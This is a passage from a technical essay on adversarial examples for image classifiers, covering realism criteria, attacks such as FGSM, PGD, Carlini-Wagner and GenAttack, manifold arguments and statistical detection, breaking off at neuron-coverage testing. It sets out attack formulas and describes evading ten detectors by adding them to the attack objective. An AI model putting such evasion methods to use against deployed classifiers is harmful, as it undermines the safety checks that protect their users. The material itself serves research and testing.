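# Finding adversarial examples in deep learning: how realistic are the results of the main attack and testing methods?

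## What an adversarial example is and what makes one realistic

An adversarial example is an input that a trained machine-learning model gets wrong although a person would see no reason for the error. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks that classify images. Such a network takes a picture as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a slight change to the pixels, sometimes one that people cannot see, can give a wrong label the highest score.

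*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a range of examples. An invisible change to a medical scan switches a tumour's classification between benign and malignant. Changing one pixel switches a traffic light's label between red and green. Two misspelt words change a medical record's classification from positive to negative. The survey uses the word "adversarial" only for historical reasons, because its definition covers any mismatch between a person's decision and the network's, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose.

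Many methods now produce adversarial examples, and most search where errors are easy to find. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, objected that testers then waste their testing budget on errors that are unrealistic or that users would rarely encounter. "Detecting" in that title means searching for inputs on which a model errs, usually before anyone relies on it. Papers on defence use the same word for recognising, while the model is running, that an incoming input is adversarial. Below, "finding" refers to the first task and "flagging" to the second.

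### The formal definition

Start from a seed, a real input $x$ with true label $y$ that the model $f$ labels correctly. Draw a norm ball around it, which is the set of all inputs within some distance $\varepsilon$:

$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

Any $x'$ in this ball with $f(x') \neq y$ counts as an adversarial example.

The subscript $p$ determines how distance is measured. The $L_\infty$ norm, the most common choice, is the largest change to any single pixel. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical $L_\infty$ radius for small colour photographs is 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

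The choice of norm determines which changes count as "small". Fog shifts nearly every pixel, many of them by a lot, so it is a large change in all three norms. A sticker on a road sign changes few pixels but changes them drastically, so it is modest in $L_0$ and very large in $L_\infty$. Both changes fall outside the usual norm ball, although a driver would still read the sign in either case.

The survey by Huang and colleagues adds the condition that a person must give $x'$ the same label as $x$. Many papers omit this condition and rely on the small radius to ensure it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why. The broadest definition would count as adversarial every input for which the model's label differs from that of a "labelling oracle", a person or system that can give the correct label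 for any input. There is usually no such oracle for an image that a program has just generated. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

With a norm ball, someone labels the seed once, and everything nearby inherits the label. The workarounds are worse where there is no labelled seed nearby. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells and labels each cell that has no data by a vote among the model's own predictions. The paper openly assumes only that the model beats random guessing there, but this still means checking the model against its own answers.

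### Five criteria and a stop sign

"Realistic" can mean at least five things. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a stop sign correctly but misclassifies four altered versions of it: one with a faint, computed pattern of pixel noise, one with a sticker on the sign, one in fog, and one so blurred that nobody could tell what it shows.

Label preservation means that the altered image still has the seed's true label, so the model's different answer is a real error. Validity is weaker and requires only that people can recognise the input as belonging to the task, here as a picture of some road sign. Naturalness means that the image looks to people like ordinary data, without visible artefacts. Operational likelihood is the chance that this input, or one very like it, occurs in use. Feasibility means that an attacker could produce the input in the real system, given its physical and technical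 constraints.

| Version | Label preservation | Validity | Naturalness | Operational likelihood | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | yes | yes | yes, while it stays invisible | close to nil | only with access to the digital image |
| Sticker | yes | yes | doubtful | low, for a pattern that fools the model | yes |
| Fog | yes, until the sign vanishes | yes | yes | high in some places | hardly |
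| Heavy blur | undecidable | no | no | depends on the lens | yes, with a smeared lens |

No version meets every criterion. The noise does well on the criteria that concern appearance, but a camera would produce that particular pattern only by an unlikely chance. Fog does poorly on appearance, but a camera could easily encounter it. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case in which testers added rain to a road scene and a driving controller turned left when it should have turned right.

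The blurred photograph is the hardest row to judge. Tramèr and colleagues put inputs that no person can label into a "garbage class", and under that scheme the model cannot be wrong about the photograph, because there is no right answer. An engineer might reply that the sign is still at the junction and that wet lenses are common. Both views are reasonable, but no classifier can recover a sign that the image no longer contains, so the engineer is describing a fault of the whole vehicle, which ought to flag the frame and slow down.

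The wet lens also shows that adversarial examples likely to occur in operation are not always natural. Zhao and colleagues claim that they are, though they accept that natural examples may be unlikely to occur in operation. Their claim works as a rule of thumb, but a camera with a dead column of pixels is another exception, because it constantly produces images with visible artefacts.

### Accidents, attacks and the operational profile

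Operational likelihood is the criterion of realism for accidental failures, and feasibility is the criterion for deliberate attacks. In an accident, the input depends on the weather, the road and the camera, so what matters is how often they produce one that the model gets wrong. An attacker can choose the input, so a sticker that fools the model is dangerous even if nothing like it appears in ordinary traffic. The only protection is the difficulty of making the sticker, attaching it and getting it into the camera's view. Zhao and colleagues confine their work to accidents because it is hard to describe an attacker's behaviour by a probability distribution over inputs. Naturalness matters to an attacker only where somebody is going to look at the input.

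Software reliability engineers describe how likely different uses of a program are with an operational profile, which John Musa set out in a 1993 article in *IEEE Software*. In its simplest form, the profile is a list of operations with their probabilities, which add up to 1. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of a telephone service: an answered voice call to a subscriber with no pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17, and a fax call 0.15, with other operations making up the rest. A tester who draws test cases according to these probabilities uses the program roughly as its users will.

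Images do not come in a list, so for a classifier the profile becomes a probability density $Op(x)$ over all possible inputs. In their reliability paper Zhao and colleagues use it to define the probability that the model misclassifies the next input:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. Each pocket of errors counts in proportion to the traffic through it. Say that one input in ten million falls into some region and the model gets every one of them wrong. Repairing that region lowers $\lambda$ by one in ten million. A region that receives 1% of the traffic, with a 1% error rate, contributes a thousand times as much.

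Ordinary test accuracy is also an estimate of this kind, but only if the test set resembles the inputs the model receives in use. Often it does not, because people tend to collect similar amounts of data for each class so that the model does well on all of them, whereas some road signs are more common than others.

The standard evidence on how uneven usage can be is a 1984 paper by E. N. Adams on IBM software. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found that about a third of the bugs in some systems would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. Slides from a 2005 talk at the International Conference on Software Engineering give a much higher share for the same study, more than 60%. On either figure, a tester could remove a large part of the bugs without any user noticing. Such data are scarce. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that Adams could relate faults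 to usage only because IBM charged its customers by machine usage.

Zhao and colleagues apply the lesson to neural networks by analogy, without measuring it there. The analogy seems sound about the budget, but it is a separate empirical question whether adversarial examples are spread as unevenly over real use as Adams's bugs were.

### Whether distance can guarantee the label

Most search methods rely on the radius of the ball to preserve the label, and the radius is usually justified by a property called r-separation. A dataset is r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this separation in four image collections by finding the $L_\infty$ distance from each training image to its nearest neighbour with a different label. They excluded a few duplicates and very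 noisy images. The values in the last column below are calculated by simple division.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes ($2r$) | $r$ as a multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

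Zhao and colleagues report that $r$ is three to seven times the usual radius. The original gives that range for $2r$, so the margin is half what they report.

Yang and colleagues wanted the result for a theorem. If classes are $2r$ apart, balls of radius $r$ around differently labelled images do not overlap, so a classifier can in principle be fully accurate and keep its predictions under changes smaller than $r$. Testers use the result to decide how far to search. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) search only within a ball of radius $r$ around the seed, to guarantee that whatever they find still has the seed's label.

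Yang's measurement covers only the images in the dataset, so it doesn't guarantee what people would call the images in between, where the search for adversarial examples takes place. Tramèr and colleagues tested such images using MNIST digits. For a given digit, their program found the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to build an altered image within a fixed distance of the original. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, below the $r$ of about 0.37 that follows from Yang's measurement, 21% of the automatic and 26% of the hand-made alterations succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, just above $r$, 37% and 88% succeeded.

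If an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, a tester using the norm-ball definition counts the correct answer, "5", as an error and the wrong answer, "3", as robust. One model was mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy under any change up to 0.4, but on the hand-made digits it agreed with people 12% of the time.

These images were constructed deliberately, so they do not show how often an ordinary attack produces an image whose true label has changed. That is probably rare at the small radii in the table. But the problem extends beyond digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 (0.098) reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and this is also less than the measured $r$ of 0.106. It is therefore reasonable to expect a search that stays near 8/255 to preserve labels, but people need to check the output of a search that uses the whole of $r$.

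Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that fixes this problem would be no easier than solving the original classification task. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one could classify any image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Pixel distances are far from meeting this condition, and *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term "misalignment" for cases where an example lies closer to one from another class than to its own class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that some pairs of classes are easier to turn into each other than others, so a single radius for a whole dataset is hard to justify.

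Separation can fail outside these image collections. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that eight of the thirteen datasets it measured were separated. The other five contained nearly identical examples with different labels, mostly where the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values.

### What the similarity metrics measure

Asking people about every image is slow, so papers commonly report a number instead. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels of the seed and the altered image:

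$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE on a decibel scale, as $20\log_{10}(\mathrm{MAX}/\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}})$, where MAX is the highest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Both are crude measures of naturalness, in the narrow sense that the change is hard to see. For example, brightening a photograph evenly by 8 steps out of 255 gives an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of about 30 decibels. Adding and subtracting 8 steps in a speckled pattern gives the same values, though the first picture looks untouched and the second may look grainy.

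The structural similarity index (SSIM) distinguishes uniform brightening from speckle. It multiplies three comparisons between the images, of brightness, contrast and structure (how pixel values rise and fall together), and gives identical images a score of 1. Uniform brightening affects only the brightness factor, while speckle also damages the structure. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights that its designers fitted to human judgements of similarity.

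All four metrics compare an image with its seed, and closeness to a seed is a poor substitute for the other criteria. A foggy photograph scores badly even though it is natural. A small change can also alter what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same $L_2$ size to the original, and the noise was imperceptible. Changes of equal $L_2$ size have equal MSE and PSNR, so neither metric can be used to determine whether a change preserves the label.

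The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. An image network called Inception-v3 turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the sets are in the mean and covariance of those features. It is a proxy for the naturalness of a batch and, if the reference set comes from the setting where the tested model is used, a very loose one for operational likelihood. One bizarre image among thousands barely changes the score. None of these metrics measures feasibility. Huang and colleagues, who use MSE, PSNR and SSIM to guide their search, call them indicators, not the true distribution of natural images.

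To estimate how likely an input is, testers need a model of the data. Raw images have too many dimensions to model directly, so testers use generative models, which learn from examples to produce new data. These models commonly use a latent space, which represents each image by a small number of features. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into such features and rebuild the images from them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step until it can turn pure noise into an image. Huang and colleagues point out that a latent space retains the features but easily loses fine changes to pixels. The clean stop sign and the one with adversarial noise may therefore have nearly the same position in the latent space, in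 which case the model assigns them nearly the same likelihood.

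## Attacks that search a small region around an input

The best-known attacks for finding adversarial examples start at a seed and search nearby pixel values until the model's label changes. Their inventors wanted to break classifiers reliably and judged an attack by how often it succeeded and how small a change it needed.

Most of these attacks adapt the method used to train models. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss function $L$, which is large when the model gives an example's true label a low probability. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss. To do this, it needs the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals.

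### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no point in the $L_\infty$ ball would have a higher loss.

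With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the brightness range, the step gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST digits and a deeper network one of 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues defend such a large change by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. This is a reason to think the altered digits keep their correct labels, but it remains open whether anyone would ever give the model a digit on grey speckle.

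Projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back into the norm ball whenever a step leaves it. For the $L_\infty$ norm, it reduces any pixel change larger than the limit to the limit. Users usually start PGD from a random point in the ball and often run it again from other random points.

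In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, in directions at almost right angles to one another. They took this as evidence that PGD finds about the highest loss that any gradient-based attack could find. It also means that the ball around one image contains many different adversarial examples with about equal loss. The starting point determines which of them PGD returns, and nothing in the procedure favours the one that a camera would be most likely to produce.

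### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the radius and maximise the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model return a chosen wrong label $t$. The $L_2$ version of their attack solves

$$\text{minimise}\;\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, g(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

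$$g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, before the scores are converted into probabilities. The function $g$ is positive when some other label outscores $t$, and zero or negative when $t$ has the highest score. Setting $\kappa$ above zero requires $t$ to outscore the other labels by a clear margin. The constant $c$ balances the two goals, and the attack tries several values of $c$ and prefers the smallest that works.

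The constraint keeps every pixel between black and white. Carlini and Wagner enforce it by expressing each pixel as a function whose output always stays in that range, then round each value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Most earlier work skipped the rounding. This omission rarely matters when an attack changes pixels by 10%, but Carlini and Wagner's changes are so small that rounding can undo them.

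Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image. In one case they fooled Inception v3, a large image classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

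### AutoAttack

Many other defences looked strong only because the attack that tested them was weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by 1,000 leaves its labels unchanged, but pushes its probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction in which to move the input, so the model looks robust.

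They replaced the loss with a ratio in which any such multiplier cancels:

$$\frac{Z_{\text{wrong}}-Z_{\text{true}}}{Z_{\text{first}}-Z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest score of any wrong label minus the true label's score, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. They also made the step size adaptive. It starts at $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

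AutoAttack combines two of these improved PGD attacks, one for each loss, with FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and checks the model's output scores. All four must stay within the same norm ball and the valid range of pixel values. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard used it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

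### GenAttack

A real attacker may have no gradient to follow. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, assume black-box access, in which the attacker submits images and sees only the model's probability for each label. Their genetic algorithm starts with a population of copies of the seed, each with different random noise inside the $L_\infty$ ball, and scores every copy by its fitness:

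$$F(x')=\log p_t(x')-\log\sum_{j\neq t}p_j(x')$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of label $j$ and $t$ is again the chosen wrong label. The fittest copy passes unchanged into the next generation. To make each of the others, the program picks two parents, with fitter ones more likely to be picked, takes each pixel value from one parent or the other, adds a little random noise, and clips the result back into the ball. It stops when the model labels the best copy as $t$.

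An earlier black-box attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time. A complete estimate for a 299-by-299 colour photograph would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids complete estimates, but it still needed 237 times as many queries as GenAttack against Inception v3 and more than 2,000 times as many on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

GenAttack is more feasible than attacks that require stealing the model, but it still requires a service that returns every label's probability and accepts exact pixel values. An attacker who holds a printed pattern up to a camera can't control the exact pixel values the model receives.

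### What stands in for realism

The five objectives contain the model's outputs, a label and, in the Carlini-Wagner attack, the size of the change. The constraints contain the seed, a distance and the range of pixel values. Neither the objectives nor the constraints include the density $Op(x)$, the likelihood of the input occurring in use, or any other measure of how common an input is.

Some of the vocabulary suggests otherwise. Carlini and Wagner call a result "valid" if its pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a test that pure static passes. Croce and Hein call the norm ball the "feasible set", a standard term in optimisation for the points that satisfy the constraints, whether or not an attacker could produce them. They also write $\mathcal{D}$ for the range of pixel values, while Mądry and colleagues use the same letter for the true data distribution:

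$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

This is the objective of adversarial training, which fits the weights $\theta$ to attacked images. Seeds are drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, but the search inside the brackets takes the worst $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$, however improbable it is.

Goodfellow and colleagues also generated images of random static and took one gradient step from each towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, such as "frog" or "airplane". On average over the ten classes, the model labelled the static as the chosen class 75% of the time. The search works even when there is no picture to begin with, so an adversarial image gets its realism from the seed image and from the limit on how far the attack can move from it.

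A small distance in a norm is weak evidence that two images look alike to people. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A slight shift or rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, though people still see the same picture. They also showed people images altered within distances that attack papers had treated as small, and the alterations changed how people labelled some of them. Carlini and Wagner had already conceded that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they left the search for a better one to others.

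The size of a change is also a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, note that early work on fooling spam filters let the attacker rewrite the whole message, whereas the later literature might allow changes to only a few characters, though the filter fails in both cases. They think the insistence on tiny changes has led to misconceptions about security. They are plainly right about spam, because the spammer only needs the message to sell something.

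### How likely the pattern is to arise by chance

A linear model shows why the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Suppose a model scores a 784-pixel image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, and every weight is +0.05 or −0.05. An attacker lowers the score by moving every pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each pixel's change lowers the score by 0.005, so the total drop is $784\times0.05\times0.1=3.92$.

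If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each pixel's change, the change is just as large in every norm, but most of the contributions cancel. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of $0.05\times0.1\times\sqrt{784}=0.14$. The shift from the attack is therefore 28 standard deviations from this average. This multiple is the square root of the number of input values, so it grows with the image and would be 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values. Unequal weights reduce it, to about 22 in the 784-pixel case if the weights follow a normal distribution.

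The coin tosses reproduce the attack only if all 784 come out right, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{236}$. Every other speckle pattern is just as improbable, and each noisy photograph contains one. But almost all patterns shift the score by less than 0.5, and only the attack's pattern lowers it by the full 3.92.

A wrong label seldom needs the full shift, however. It needs only enough to use up the image's margin, the amount by which its score clears the threshold between labels. For the same model:

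| Margin | Change per pixel that an attack needs | Chance that random-sign noise of 0.1 per pixel causes the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.008 | about 1 in 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 | 0.026 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | practically nil |

An attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$ succeeds on all four images, even though ordinary noise would soon expose the first image's weakness and would never expose the last one's. The size of the smallest successful change distinguishes these two images, so minimum-distance attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's are more informative about accidents than a success rate at a fixed radius.

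In experiments with real networks, too, random noise rarely finds these directions. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on FGSM examples instead reduced the figure to 17.9%.

Researchers disagree about whether real networks behave like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear pieces that make up a network's function and found more breaks between pieces in the FGSM direction than in random directions. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of Goodfellow's explanation. However, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from seeds to their adversarial examples and found that the target label's raw score changed almost linearly, with correlations above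 0.9. The two findings are compatible because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. The arithmetic of the example requires only that the score change almost linearly, as Carlini and Wagner found.

### The link to errors under noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, draw nearly the opposite moral from the same geometry. Add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of a seed, and let $\mu$ be the share of the noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the $L_2$ distance from the seed to the nearest error is exactly

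$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ gives a distance of 0.23. The noisy copies themselves lie much farther away, at about 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, because the noise affects all 3,072 values at once. A model that fails on 1% of these distant copies must therefore have an error more than twenty times closer to the seed.

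To see whether this holds for neural networks, Ford and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they measured the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. The results for most images were close to the linear prediction. In two-dimensional slices through image space, the PGD error and an error from random noise lay in the same connected region. They conclude that such close adversarial examples are unsurprising, given how often these models misclassify noisy images.

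One of their results, which assumes nothing about the model or the shape of the error region, is that at least half of the noisy copies must lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For clean seeds, the formula is only an empirical regularity, and individual cases deviate from it. For one photograph of a panda, the linear model predicted an error of one kind at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found it at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found a different error at 0.024.

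These results don't make the attack pattern itself more likely to occur. At the usual radius of 0.031, an FGSM example on CIFAR-10 lies 1.7 from its seed in $L_2$ distance. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ would have to reach 17 standard deviations in that one direction to move the input as far. Random noise sometimes reaches the near edge of a region of misclassified inputs, while the attack's output lies deep inside it. The output can indicate that the region exists, but it is a poor sample of the errors that noise causes.

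How well a nearby adversarial example predicts errors under noise depends on how noisy the real system is. A $\sigma$ of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, which is heavy grain. If the nearest error stays at a distance of 0.23 and the noise is halved, the error rate under the linear formula falls from 1% to less than two in a million. At $\sigma=0.01$ it is effectively zero. A nearby adversarial example may well be a sign of future accidents for a cheap camera at night, but in good light it is almost no evidence that noise will cause accidents.

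### On or off the data distribution

Researchers often make the stronger claim that adversarial examples lie outside the data distribution. This claim usually relies on the manifold assumption. Serban and colleagues explain that nearly all possible arrays of pixels are meaningless, and that the meaningful ones lie on thin, curved surfaces, or manifolds, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along such a surface turns or thickens a digit, while moving off it adds something that no digit has, such as speckle. Goodfellow and colleagues had already suspected that models behave sensibly only on a thin manifold around the training data.

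*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) applied the idea to a controlled visual task, with training that approximated an unlimited supply of data. Restricting the search to the manifold reduced adversarial errors by 90%. The remaining errors lay close to the true boundary between classes and resembled cases that people also find difficult. Without the restriction, adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training on images with added noise, which thickens the manifold, had a similar effect to restricting the search.

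In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) reached a compatible result on real images, using generative models to approximate the manifold, and on synthetic letters, whose manifold they knew exactly. Ordinary attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. A search through the latent space, which stays on the manifold, also found errors, and these behaved like ordinary test errors. More training data reduced them but did little against ordinary attacks. This matters to a tester with a limited budget because the two searches find different faults.

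A third line of evidence comes from measuring likelihood directly. For *PixelDefend* (2017), Song, Kim and colleagues trained a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities to get a probability for the whole image. Adversarial examples from several attacks had unusually low probabilities compared with the training images. This gives some support to the claim that adversarial examples are abnormal, but a model that predicts pixels from their neighbours will give a low probability to almost any image with fine speckle, including harmless speckle from a camera sensor. If the training images are cleaner than the pictures the system will receive in use, an image that is ordinary in use can also get a low probability because it differs from the training images.

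The main counterexample uses artificial data. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, so the manifold was known exactly. One network made no errors on millions of random points, but a gradient search that stayed on the sphere still found errors close to ordinary points. They proved that errors must lie this close whenever the error region has an appreciable size. For instance, if one point in a million on a sphere of radius 1 is an error, half of all points lie within about 0.21 of an error, whereas two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

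Adversarial examples therefore need not lie off the manifold, and a theory that explains them purely by their being off it is wrong. But the spheres also show that being on the manifold is a weak test of realism. Each of those errors is as legitimate a data point as any other on the sphere, yet a user drawing points at random would go through millions before finding one. How likely an error is in use depends on the total probability of the error region, which can't be determined from the distance to the nearest error or its position on the manifold alone.

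For photographs, the evidence suggests that standard attacks mostly produce images off the manifold. This evidence comes from controlled tasks and learned approximations of the manifold. Nobody knows the true manifold of real photographs, so the results can't be checked against it.

### What flagging shows about abnormality

If attack outputs are statistically abnormal, a statistical test should be able to detect them. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tried one called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. A function called a kernel scores how similar two inputs are, and the MMD between two sets is large when inputs resemble members of their own set more than members of the other. To decide whether an MMD is large enough to matter, the tester pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and compares the original MMD with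 those of the random splits.

For most of the datasets and models, the test distinguished a set of 50 adversarial examples from real data in all 200 repetitions. The examples came from FGSM and from JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels one after another. Some cases needed 100 examples, and the test failed on digits altered to fool a decision tree. The test works on whole sets, so it cannot identify individual adversarial inputs. The results are still good evidence that a batch of crude attack outputs does not look like a batch of ordinary data.

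In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with examples from their own attack, and the maximum mean discrepancy test failed to separate them from real images, even with all 10,000 images of the CIFAR test set. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that people had misused the test, and that it does separate the two with a kernel learned by a neural network. If that is right, the distributions of real and adversarial images differ in ways that a standard kernel does not detect.

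Carlini and Wagner then examined ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs, including extra networks trained to recognise them and checks on image statistics, and could get past all ten. Where an ordinary attack failed, they added the detection method to the objective, so that the search had to fool both the classifier and the detector. This added term is the closest any of these attacks comes to taking the data distribution into account, and it is easy to satisfy. Much of the abnormality that the detectors had picked up evidently arose because the original searches did not penalise it.

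*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Florian Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to expect detection to be difficult. Suppose a system could flag or correctly label every altered input within distance $\varepsilon$ of any clean image, without flagging the clean image itself. One could then build a classifier that correctly labels any image altered by up to $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier would search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image for an input that the system does not flag, and return that input's label. The search always succeeds because the clean image is within that distance and is not flagged. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image, and since the system did not flag it, its label must be correct.

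The search would take far too long to run, so the argument does not prove that reliable flagging is impossible. But if a detector can flag nearly all adversarial inputs, then a classifier far more robust than any that researchers have trained must also exist. Several papers had claimed such detection rates. Research on statistical flagging continues, and *USAD* (2026), one of the latest proposals, cites both the MMD tests and work on adversarial examples designed to evade statistical detectors.

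These results weaken the claim that adversarial inputs are inherently abnormal, because an attacker who knows the test can usually remove whatever it measures. But removing those features doesn't make the inputs common, since a detector responds only to the features it measures, while the chance of meeting an input depends on everything that produces the data. A tester who runs PGD's output through a detector and keeps what passes discards the crudest examples, but the rest may be as improbable as the pattern 28 standard deviations out.

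## Testing guided by neuron coverage

An attack such as PGD looks for an error near each seed, and a thousand runs may all find the same weakness. Software engineers who began working on neural networks around 2017 wanted to know how much of the model their tests had exercised. They borrowed the idea from code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. A bug in a line that never runs stays hidden, and random inputs may almost never reach it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only on one particular 32-bit number.

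Code coverage tells a tester almost nothing about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines. When Pei and colleagues gave ten random inputs to each of fifteen models, those inputs ran 100% of the code every time. So they counted neurons instead. A neuron adds up weighted outputs from the previous layer and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Neuron coverage is the share of the neurons $N$ whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

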